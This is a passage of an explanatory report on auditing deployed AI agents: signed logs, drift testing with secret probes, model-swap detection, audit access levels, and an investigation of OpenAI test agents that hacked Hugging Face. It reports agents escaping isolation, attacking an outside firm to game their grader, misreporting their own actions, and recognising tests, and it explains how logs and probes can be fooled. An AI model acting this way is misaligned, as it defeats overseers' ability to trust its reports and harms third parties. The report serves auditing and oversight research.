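The Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (*AIVS*; Stone, 2026) is a proposed format that needs no registry or witnesses. Despite its name, it is another individual's Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. The agent's software puts a session's log, a signature, the public key and a short checking program into one compressed file. The recipient runs the program, offline if necessary, to check whether the log is intact.

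The weak point is the public key in the file, which Stone acknowledges is "self-asserted" and leaves to some outside registry to authenticate. A supplier, or anyone who intercepts the file, could rewrite the log, sign it with a new key and enclose that key. Under the rules of *The Agent Record*, such a file could be "unanchored" at best. The signature is also optional. The checking program arrives in the same file, so a forger could include one that always prints "VERIFIED". Stone offers a separate copy of the program for companies that ban bundled scripts, and every recipient would be wise to use it.

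The hash chain also covers less than the draft's summary suggests. Each entry's hash includes only the entry's number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and the previous hash, although Stone writes that a change to any field is detectable. The hash leaves out the action's inputs and outputs so that the software can shorten or redact them later. For a payment, those fields would hold the amount and the recipient, so someone could change the recipient from supplier B to supplier C and the chain would still pass verification.

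The listed checking steps also omit a comparison between the log's recalculated fingerprint and the one the signature covers. They verify the chain and the signature separately, so a rewritten log could pass alongside a genuine signature from the original log. The program itself may make this comparison, but a developer who followed only the written steps would not.

These files would still be useful if the supplier sent one to the firm after every session. The firm could then detect any later change, including a change of recipient, by comparing whole files with its own copies.

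### A record of what shaped the agent

An intact memory log shows when the invoice agent stored its note but may not show why. In *Cognitive Behavioral Provenance and Integrity (CBPI) for Autonomous AI Agents*, Reilly (2026) proposes a log of what shaped an agent's behaviour after deployment. The proposal is a first version by a single independent author. It borrows from behaviourist psychology, in which rewards make an action more frequent and punishments make it rarer. For an agent, a reward might be a good rating from staff or a successful tool call. Each entry in the chain records the situation, the agent's action, what followed and who was responsible, and includes that party's signature.

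In Reilly's invented example, staff give an agent poor ratings when it refers cases to a human. One week's log shows 41 punishments for this and 3 rewards. Each rating may be reasonable, but together they discourage the agent from asking for help. The invoice agent could have changed in the same way if busy staff had marked it down for every bill it held back.

CBPI also includes a drift index:

drift index = Σ wᵢ × d(current measures of behaviour i, baseline measures of behaviour i)

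The distance d runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The owner must declare the weights in advance and should give extra weight to rare behaviours that matter for oversight. Suppose referrals to staff are 1% of the agent's actions and stop completely, so that d is 1. The index rises by only 0.01 if the weights are based on frequency, but by 0.3 if the owner has given referrals a weight of 0.3.

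Signed entries in the same chain record changes to the baseline and the warning thresholds. Having a date and signature for every change would help with providers that choose a convenient baseline. At the strictest of CBPI's three levels, the owner must also regularly commit the chain's latest hash to a public blockchain or a similar log. Whoever runs that log must be independent of the people whose rewards and punishments it covers. Without such an outside reference, an attacker could rewrite the chain, just as the engineer rewrote the four events.

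Reilly reports no trial of the method, and one of its requirements looks hard to meet. The owner must classify each event when it happens, but the draft defines a reward as an event that makes an action more frequent, which no one can observe until later. It is also unclear how much of a language-model agent's change fits this scheme, because a note copied from a supplier's email can alter what the agent does without anyone rewarding it.

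### What an intact log leaves out

If nobody edits event 2, the log can prove that the note about supplier B has been in memory since 9 March, but not that supplier B ever earned the exemption. Ferro and Schrock (2026), in *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, warn that a signed record can "preserve poisoned content with high integrity". Recording where each memory came from would help. *MutMem* (2026) describes the MemLineage system, which signs memory entries and tracks which ones derive from others, so that material from outside cannot justify a sensitive action. If the note came from supplier B's own email, such a check might have stopped the payment.

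The contents of a memory store may also differ from what the model reads. OpenClaw, for example, cuts off long files. Ferro and Schrock propose that the software between the store and the model sign a record of the exact text it passes on, along with how many entries it left out and why. The record doesn't show that the model received the text or used it.

Events that never reach the log are a harder problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that anchors agents' logs to a blockchain, protects the events it receives but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that it receives them all. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a log's completeness needs a separate check against a record that the agent does not write.

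Zhao's worked example is a firm's claim that a person approves every email its agent sends outside. The auditor compares the agent's log with the logs of the server that grants permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, and the gateway delivered it, but the server's log has no matching permission. That email disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete. For another email, the relevant hour of the server's log is missing, so the right verdict is "undecidable".

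For the invoice agent, the bank statement can serve the same purpose as the gateway's log. A payment on the statement but not in the agent's log is an omission, and an entry for a payment the bank never made is an invention or a failed attempt. Many memories have no such outside record. *Hearsay* (2026) describes creating one by keeping a separate ledger that copies every request to the model and every reply. Software then compares the ledger with the agent's own record in both directions. The comparison has to be automated because readers who received the ledger answered questions no better. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and the ledger can show only that the agent produced them.

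An agent's behaviour can also change while its memory stays the same. If the host switches to a cheaper model in April, every seal still matches, every consistency proof holds and the witnesses sign as before. The firm could confirm that nobody had tampered with the memory file, yet the agent might now pay bills it would once have held back.

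## Measuring behavioural drift from outside

To find out whether the agent now treats invoices differently, someone has to give it invoices and compare its decisions with those it made in January.

### The test, step by step

A probe is a test input, in this case an invoice the tester has prepared. The tester first writes down which probes to use, what to count and how large a difference to treat as drift. Giving a third party a hash of this plan makes selective reporting harder.

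In January, the tester runs the probes on a copy of the agent and records each decision as the baseline. The copy needs a dummy payment tool and a memory that it can read but not change. If it could write to its memory, it would remember the test invoices, and the test would alter the agent it was measuring.

The tester then repeats the probes on the unchanged agent, preferably several times and on different days. Some decisions will differ because a language model's output is partly random. These differences are the replication variance. In June, the tester runs the probes on the current agent and checks whether the change since January is too large to be replication variance.

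Suppose the agent refuses to pay 3% of the test invoices in January and 5% in June. With n probes each time, the usual test statistic is

z = (0.05 − 0.03) / √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / n)

where 0.04 is the average of the two rates. An unchanged agent produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. With 1,000 probes each time, z is about 2.3, which is fair evidence of a change. With 100 probes, z is about 0.7, and chance alone would often produce that.

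If the firm tests every week at this 5% level, it should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year on average. These will tend to cluster because every test uses the same January baseline. If refusals happened to be low that month, every later week will look high. Dividing the 5% by 52 raises the threshold to about 3.3 and limits the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%, but the test then needs many more probes to detect a real change.

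| Probes each time | z if refusals rise from 3% to 5% | Chance of detecting a true rise, threshold 1.96 | Chance of detecting a true rise, threshold 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 11% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 15% |
| 1,500 | 2.8 | 80% | 31% |
| 3,300 | 4.1 | 99% | 80% |

The formula also assumes that chance affects each probe separately. Suppose five January runs of the unchanged agent gave 22, 38, 27, 41 and 22 refusals per 1,000. The average is 30, or 3%. The formula implies a standard deviation of about 5.4, but the standard deviation of these runs is about 9. Something must be affecting many probes at once, perhaps a setting on the host's servers that varies from day to day. With this wider spread, 50 refusals in June are about 2.0 standard errors above the January average. Because only five runs were used to estimate the spread, the tester would need a gap of almost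 2.8 standard errors before calling this drift.

Replication variance can be large. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) repeated the same financial-advice conversations under identical conditions. Models run locally with random word choice switched off made the same recommendations each time, but recommendations from models behind commercial APIs differed by 0.174 to 0.230 on a scale where 0 means no difference. A provider that ignored this variance could report drift of 0.2 for an agent that had not changed.

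A small z statistic does not prove that an agent has stayed the same. If the agent refuses 3 of 100 invoices in each of two tests, its true refusal rate could still have moved by nearly 5 percentage points between them. A tester who wants to report "no drift" should decide in advance which changes are too small to matter, say those under 2 points, and show that the whole range of plausible changes falls within that limit. With 1,000 probes per test and a 3% refusal rate both times, the range is about 1.5 points in either direction, which is within the 2-point limit.

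An overall rate can also hide the change that matters most. The invoice agent stopped double-checking supplier B. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 probes are doubtful bills from supplier B, and the agent refuses all 10 in January but pays all 10 in June. Total refusals fall from 30 to 20, and z is only about −1.4. For supplier B alone, a complete reversal would happen by chance about once in 90,000 tries. But a tester who examines 100 suppliers separately at the 5% level will find about five false changes. The plan should therefore name the important groups in advance, and the tester should confirm any unexpected change with new probes.

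### Secret and realistic probes

A host that knows the probes can prepare for them, for example by using the approved model only for the test invoices.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, studied this problem for the tools that agents use. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test requests and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those requests, strips out details such as timestamps, and compares the new answers with the stored ones. A dishonest tool that knows a fixed set of probes can answer all of them correctly, however many there are. If the probes are secret and the tool behaves correctly on a fraction ρ of requests, the chance of catching it with m probes is

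1 − ρᵐ

The tester needs 59 secret probes to have a 95% chance of catching a tool that is wrong on 5% of requests, and 299 if the tool is wrong on only 1%. Testing an agent generally takes more probes because its decisions, unlike most tools' answers, vary from run to run.

Secret probes become known to the host as it processes them. A tester could keep a pool of 20,000 past invoices and draw a new random 1,000 for each test. The z formula still works, because it compares two random samples from the same pool. A smaller public set remains useful because it lets outsiders repeat the test and look for errors in the method.

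Even secret probes fail if none triggers the changed behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with versions that returned wrong values after approval. Without checks, wrong values reached the agent in 15 of the tasks. With ProbeID running every stored probe, they still reached it in 9. All the remaining errors came from two tools. One answered queries about data stored earlier in the session, but the probes queried data that had never been stored. The other accepted only seven distinct test requests, and none triggered the fault. The agent's task-completion score was perfect throughout, so a firm monitoring only that score would not have detected the errors.

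An agent that recognises a test may behave differently even if the host is honest. Invented company names, round amounts or a payment tool that always replies instantly could reveal the test. Suppose the agent recognises half of the probes and handles those as it did in January. A true rise in refusals from 3% to 5% then looks like a rise from 3% to 4%, and the tester needs about 5,300 probes each time instead of 1,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the agent recognises all of the probes, no number of them is enough to detect the rise. A newer model may also be better at spotting tests, so its test results could change even if its handling of real invoices has not.

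The best way to keep the agent from recognising a test is to make the probes from the firm's own past invoices, alter the details, and send them through the usual channel at the usual times. The tester can also ask staff to recheck a random sample of the agent's real decisions. If the agent handles real invoices much less carefully than similar probes, it has probably recognised the test, and the results are weak evidence of how it does its ordinary work.

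Realistic probes should include requests that only seem to fall within the agent's job. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source program that reads an agent's description of its own skills and writes three kinds of probe. For a weather agent, an ordinary request is for the weather in Paris, and an out-of-scope request is to schedule a meeting. A "near-miss" request is for the amount of snow Boston had last winter, which sounds like the agent's job but concerns past weather rather than current conditions. Red Hat says violations cluster around near misses, though it gives no figures. For the invoice agent, a good near miss would be an invoice with a note asking the firm to change the supplier's bank account.

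Some probes also have to be long, because an agent may follow a rule at first and break it later. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code urged them to break it. In one experiment, the rule told OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments argued for checking again. As judged by a second model, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth task.

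Observers can also easily miss what an agent has stopped doing. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The agents' permanent goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but they first had to pursue profit. Afterwards, they had to buy low-emission shares and sell the polluting ones they had collected. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 simulations, but in the hardest setting its drift score for failing to sell was 0.72 out of 1. The other agents also tended to drift more through inaction than through action. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the invoice agent has the same kind of fault, because it omits a check.

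Arike and colleagues measured drift against a matching run without the pressure or the temporary goal. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift score was 0.2. They ran 20 such pairs for each setting, which allows for some variation between runs. But they counted any negative score as zero before averaging, so random variation would give even an agent that had not drifted an average score slightly above zero.

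### Detecting a silent change of model

Counting decisions can miss a change of model if the new model decides most cases the same way. A test that compares whole answers is more sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed one in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether an API serves the model it is supposed to. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a two-sample test to estimate whether both sets could have come from the same source.

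If the models are the same, an answer from the API should resemble the trusted answers as closely as the trusted answers resemble each other. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

One way to measure similarity is to compare two answers position by position and count the matching characters. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 within each set of answers and 0.60 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.20. To judge whether 0.20 is large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and see how often MMD² is at least 0.20. If that almost never happens, the API is probably serving something else.

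This test needs only the text of the answers, but later methods use more information. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a "rank-based uniformity test" that Zhu and colleagues published the same year. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by how probable each is under the local copy. If the models match, the ranks spread evenly from top to bottom across prompts. The tester needs a copy whose word probabilities are visible, so an outsider could use the method for a public model such as Kimi K2.5 but not for Claude. The paper's own method relies on a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Two runs of the same model with the same seed should give nearly the same text, so a substituted model would be hard to hide, but the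 method requires the host's cooperation.

Chen and colleagues report that Leshin and colleagues proposed in 2026 to track models behind APIs with behavioural fingerprints. A behavioural fingerprint is a stored pattern of responses that a tester can compare with later ones. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose including such a fingerprint in an agent's formal identity, alongside its keys, a hash of its model and a record of the person responsible for it. They argue that the fingerprint would expose a swapped model even if a corrupt certificate issuer had vouched for the new one. This would work only if the fingerprint covered enough behaviour to tell the two models apart.

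For a closed model, the tester usually has no trusted copy and must compare new answers with earlier ones, say from January. A difference in June then shows that something has changed, but not what the API is now serving. Intermittent changes are particularly hard to detect. If the host sends one request in ten to another model, MMD² is only a hundredth of what it would be if every request went there. Anthropic's 2025 faults, which affected only some requests, would have been difficult to catch this way.

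Tests of whole answers also react to harmless differences in wording. An agent with five months of new memories will write differently even if it makes the same decisions. These tests are therefore most useful on the model alone, with the agent's memory removed. To find out whether the agent's conduct has changed, the tester still has to count its decisions.

### The same memory on a different model

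In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (November 2026), Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested many owners' assumption that moving an agent's instructions and memory to a new model preserves its behaviour. They gave three public models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners.

The test had 96 workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose from a list of options in a specific case, and chose again after someone challenged its decision. Another model judged whether the final choice followed the rules. Kang and colleagues ran each scenario five times under each of four conditions: with the memory and description, with the same material in a fresh session, without that material, and with an added reminder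 that the agent's values had not changed. Across three models, this came to 5,760 runs.

Across repeated tests, an unchanged agent's compliance rate varied by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Changing the model had a larger effect in two of the three pairs.

| Models | Difference in compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (93.8%) and Gemma4-31B (97.1%) | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (94.5%) and Gemma4-31B (97.1%) | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
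| GLM-5.3-Flash (93.8%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (94.5%) | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

This is good evidence that the same memory doesn't guarantee the same conduct, though it is weaker for the second pair, because Kang and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons and the second interval barely excludes zero. They are also too confident in concluding that switching between GLM and DeepSeek preserves the agent's identity. The interval allows a difference of up to 3.5 points, as large as the drift they found elsewhere, so a larger test might find drift there too.

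The memory and description raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have complied less than GLM did with them. The reminder that the agent's values had not changed had no clear effect on any model. The scenarios were all multiple choice, and the three memories were written for the test rather than built up through work, so the results may understate how differently two models would use five months of an agent's own notes. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which moving compressed notes to another model changed accuracy by 9 to 13 points, while memories in a fixed format transferred reliably.

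### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking an agent whether it has changed is much easier than testing it, but its answer may not match its behaviour. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, every model promised strong or absolute compliance in every run, with average scores between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. After pressure, the models broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of the runs with the original memory. Comparing only their promises would not have revealed this difference between the models.

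However, nearly any model will answer that it follows company policy. The answers never varied, so they could not have revealed drift of any size. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a question about a specific rule might have been more informative. Cathedral's benchmark has a similar weakness, because it relies on an agent's description of itself.

An agent may also lack the information it needs to answer. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, tested software that replaces the earlier part of an agent's conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long, a process called compaction. After one compaction, he asked the agent whether it had experienced any, and it said no. It correctly described the summary but insisted that this was a briefing from the start of the conversation. The agent had only the text it received, and compaction had removed the text that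 would have shown the change.

When Waites added one line giving the number of compactions, the agent answered correctly. This is a single anecdote, but the reason for the mistake applies to any agent that works this way. The remedy is also weak for auditing, because the agent was repeating a number supplied by its software and would probably repeat a false one from a dishonest host.

Some evidence favours self-reports. At the end of each simulation, Arike and colleagues asked the trading agents what goal they were generally following. Agents that had drifted more were also more likely to state a different goal, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The results may differ from those of the newer study because these agents answered after a long series of trades that they could still read, while the agents in the newer study made a general promise before seeing a case. A self-report can therefore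 be a useful warning, but it is much less useful as reassurance, because an agent that says it hasn't changed may not know that it has.

For this reason, AgentTrust checks an agent's words against a log of the tools it used. The weather agent might refuse an out-of-scope request after secretly using an undeclared tool. The refusal would score well on its own, but one such violation reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero. Using a declared tool for the wrong purpose halves the score for that probe. The log also shows when an agent answers a question about today's weather from general knowledge instead of looking it up.

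The method works only if the tester can see a reliable log. A language model judges the wording of the answers, and Red Hat warns that this model may share the agent's blind spots. AgentTrust so far tests only single exchanges, so it would miss drift like GPT-5 mini's, which took nine tasks to complete.

### Finding the cause

If the June test shows a change, the firm will want to know whether the model, the memory or the tools caused it. The most reliable method is to swap one part at a time for its January version and repeat the probes. This requires saved copies from January, and the old model may no longer be available.

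Suppose the tester can still run both models with both versions of the memory, using 5,000 probes for each combination. The tools and instructions stay as they were in January. The refusal rates might be:

| | January memory | June memory |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| June model | 3.2% | 5.0% |

The new memory alone raises refusals by 1.6 points, far more than chance would explain, while the 0.2-point rise from the new model alone is within the usual variation. The tester should so check the memory for new notes about refusing bills. If the live June agent refuses 7% of the same probes, some other difference, such as a new tool or a change in the host's software, must account for the rest.

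An agent's model and memory can also affect each other. In Kang's study, the same stored material helped Gemma but did little for the other models, so how much memory contributes may depend on the model. Testing all four combinations of model and memory would show this, while changing only one of them could hide it.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested 105 scenarios, keeping the model, tool and task the same in each and changing only what the agent remembered about its user. In one example, the agent remembered that its user liked to skim novels, and it chose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, memories of this kind led agents to choose worse values for 38% to 83% of the important tool settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories of similar length.

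The neutral-memory control shows that the memories' content caused the drift, rather than the presence of extra text. But the percentages are worst cases, because an automated process rewrote the scenarios up to four times to maximise drift. Part of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the memory and the tool's settings. When the researchers paired memories with unrelated scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

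Memory can cause harm without any such design. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues let AI office assistants build up memories from thousands of ordinary messages. Every 200 messages, they gave the same 40 probes to a copy of each assistant, with its memory set to read-only, and to an assistant with no memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the assistant without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. On two sets of artificial messages, the rate of such answers rose to between 30% and 50% for the memory systems that searched their whole history most broadly, and stayed between 10% and 20% for one that used only recent messages. The researchers had chosen probes likely to cause trouble, so the upward trend is more informative than the rates.

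They ran a similar test on OpenClaw and a related program, planting unique passwords in each agent's files to see whether it would reveal them. With no added memory, none of the 20 probes exposed a password because of memory. With 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of routine notes added, between 2 and 7 did, depending on the model and program. The numbers are small, but they rose in all seven combinations.

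Al-Tawaha and colleagues also show why a firm should not rely on a simple trend in live results. They gave an email assistant 1,867 Enron messages from the period before the company collapsed. Unsafe replies accumulated steadily whether or not the assistant had memory, because the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive. Without the comparison, the trend could have been mistaken for evidence that memory was making the assistant worse. Similarly, the invoice agent might refuse more bills in June only because suppliers had sent more doubtful ones, a problem that fixed probes avoid.

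An agent's behaviour can drift because of its tools even if its model and memory stay the same. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. The answers from 7 of them changed by more than their usual variation, even though the recorded version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools that returned new content. Three more changed after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting program. The seventh recommended different documentation pages. None of these changes appeared malicious, but any of them could have altered an agent's behaviour without leaving a trace in the agent's own files.

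To separate the effects of tools and memory, Wu and colleagues ran financial-advice sessions in pairs, one normal and one in which the tools described risky shares as safe. Recommendations within a pair differed by 0.27 to 0.67, compared with 0.174 to 0.230 between repeated normal sessions of the API models. In further tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, false tool data alone produced a difference of 0.314 and corrupted memory alone 0.186. Together they produced 0.384, less than the sum of the two, so an auditor who measured each cause separately and added the results would overstate the total.

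### Deciding whether a change is bad

None of these tests can show whether the firm should object to a change. The 20 extra invoices per 1,000 that the agent now refuses may be fraudulent ones it used to miss or genuine ones it now holds up. Staff would have to read the refused invoices to find out.

A common shortcut is to choose a score in advance and treat any fall as bad, but this depends on choosing the right score. When Wu and colleagues fed agents false risk data, the standard measure of recommendation quality stayed about the same or rose slightly, but 65% to 93% of responses included an investment too risky for the client. The figure was already 46% to 78% with accurate data, partly because the agents had only ten shares to choose from. A firm that tracked only the quality score would have missed this increase.

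Many people would welcome some kinds of drift. The coding agents that Saebo and colleagues tested were most likely to break rules that conflicted with security or privacy. One rule required them to write passwords directly into a program, which is convenient for testing but dangerous if anyone else obtains the code. An agent that stopped doing this was disobeying its owner, but it was probably also preventing a leak. However, an attacker could exploit the same tendency by adding comments with false security warnings to the code. Whether the owner should welcome the change depends on why the rule existed and who wrote the comments.

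An automatic check can't tell a legitimate update from a harmful replacement. In a later trial of ProbeID's stricter settings, one version of the check rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers, along with the harmful replacements. Someone then had to approve the new behaviour and record a new reference.

The firm can settle some of these questions in January by having staff mark the right decision for each probe, including which suppliers always need a second check. The June test would then measure mistakes as well as changes. But the right decision can change between the two tests. If supplier B has proved reliable, paying its invoices without a second check might be reasonable, and the people who approved the agent would have to decide whether to accept the change.

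## What an outside auditor can see and establish

A proper test of the June agent requires a copy of it, its January memory and a reliable log of its tool calls. The firm with the invoices has none of these. An outside auditor can examine only what the supplier or somebody else makes available, which may range from a few public posts to on-site access at the company.

### Five levels of access

| What the auditor can see | Who acted? | Is the record intact? | Has behaviour changed? |
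|---|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour | Only which account acted | No answer | Large changes in public work only |
| Answers to the auditor's queries | Only which key responds now | No answer | Yes, for the version that answers |
| Logs supplied by the provider | Yes, if the agent's key signed each action | Only where an outsider holds a copy or hash | Yes, for past decisions, if the logs are complete |
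| Memory store and its change history | Partly, from who wrote each entry | Yes, if independent witnesses signed the history as it grew | No, though it suggests what to test |
| Inside the company | Usually, including whether staff used the key | Largely, by comparing several internal systems | Yes, including old versions if copies survive |

Public behaviour is the easiest to observe. Ridgeline watched Cathedral's agent Beta through its posts and replies. An invoice agent has hardly any public behaviour, though its suppliers and the bank see its payments. A provider could mislead an observer who relies on public behaviour by having staff write or delete the agent's posts.

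Published information about agents is also scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and has no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had a published safety evaluation specific to the agent, and those evaluations may not have been done by outsiders. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, so the count reflects disclosure better than it reflects testing. Nobody seems to have published a newer count. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault at one developer could change many products at once.

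An auditor with permission to query the agent can run secret probes and measure drift. The provider could recognise the auditor's account and answer it with the approved model and a clean memory, though sending the probes through the firm's own account makes this harder. The answers come from the agent as it is now, so an auditor can't use them to establish who made a payment last week. Researchers argued in 2024 that this "black-box" access, in which an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. By late 2026 the leading AI companies had accepted in principle that outsiders should see more, but the terms were still disputed.

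Logs let an auditor examine past decisions. A provider can mislead the auditor without falsifying any entries, by choosing which dates, search terms or systems are used to select the logs. An honest provider can make a misleading selection by accident. The auditor should therefore write the search and compare the results with a record from another source, such as the firm's bank statement.

The auditor could find the 9 March note about supplier B in the memory store and would then know to include supplier B's bills in the probes. But a provider could hand over the complete store without the rules its software uses to choose what the model reads. It could also rebuild the change history, unless outsiders had kept earlier checkpoints.

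An auditor inside the company can read the code, question engineers and compare the supplied logs with the servers they came from, so deceiving such an auditor takes the cooperation of more people. The company can still limit which dates, systems and staff the auditor may see, and there may be far more material than a small team can read.

### AVERI's assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026, grades audits by how much confidence they justify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole.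 An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. If they are right, the invoice firm could not commission an audit today that would rule out deliberate deception by its supplier.

The framework is meant for developers of the most capable models, and the invoice agent's supplier may be a much smaller business. Two of the framework's recommendations are still useful to the firm. The first is to audit the whole organisation, because examining one part alone can give a false impression. The second is to attach conditions to every finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The January approval could name the model version, the tools and the memory software,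 and lapse if the supplier changed any of them. Between full audits, software would monitor the parts that change quickly, and a serious incident would trigger a new review.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit faults in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified fault. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a shared place to leave messages, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

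Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. They published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and examined only material from OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data.

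| Evidence | What the investigators received | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated in other places |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' unedited written reasoning | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope |
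| The model behind most of the attack | No access, because OpenAI had deactivated it | Nobody could test it again |

The extra visits mattered because the first transcripts couldn't show what share of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had found those transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the break-in, so they over-represented attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents took part on the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

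They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. This is a good check because it compares two separate records, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several points. The check would also miss anything agents did without posting about it.

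The investigators' main finding was that agents with impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face mostly to find clues about how the program that scored them worked, so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

The agents themselves could falsify the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that an agent had deliberately misreported. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed more skilful tampering. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

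Most of the transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators corrected the errors they noticed and expect that others remain. They found no case of an analysis agent lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

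They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's remedies would work, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, because these were outside the scope they had agreed with the company. OpenAI addressed some of this in its own account of the incident. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the company found rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the model, and wrote that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". Outsiders would need the training records to check this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers who validated key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers too.

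Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

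A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR had itself asked for more. It acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months. The August report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did on the message board, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

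One date also has support from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. Victims of an agent's actions can provide this kind of check only if they keep records and know when to look.

### The Services Australia breach

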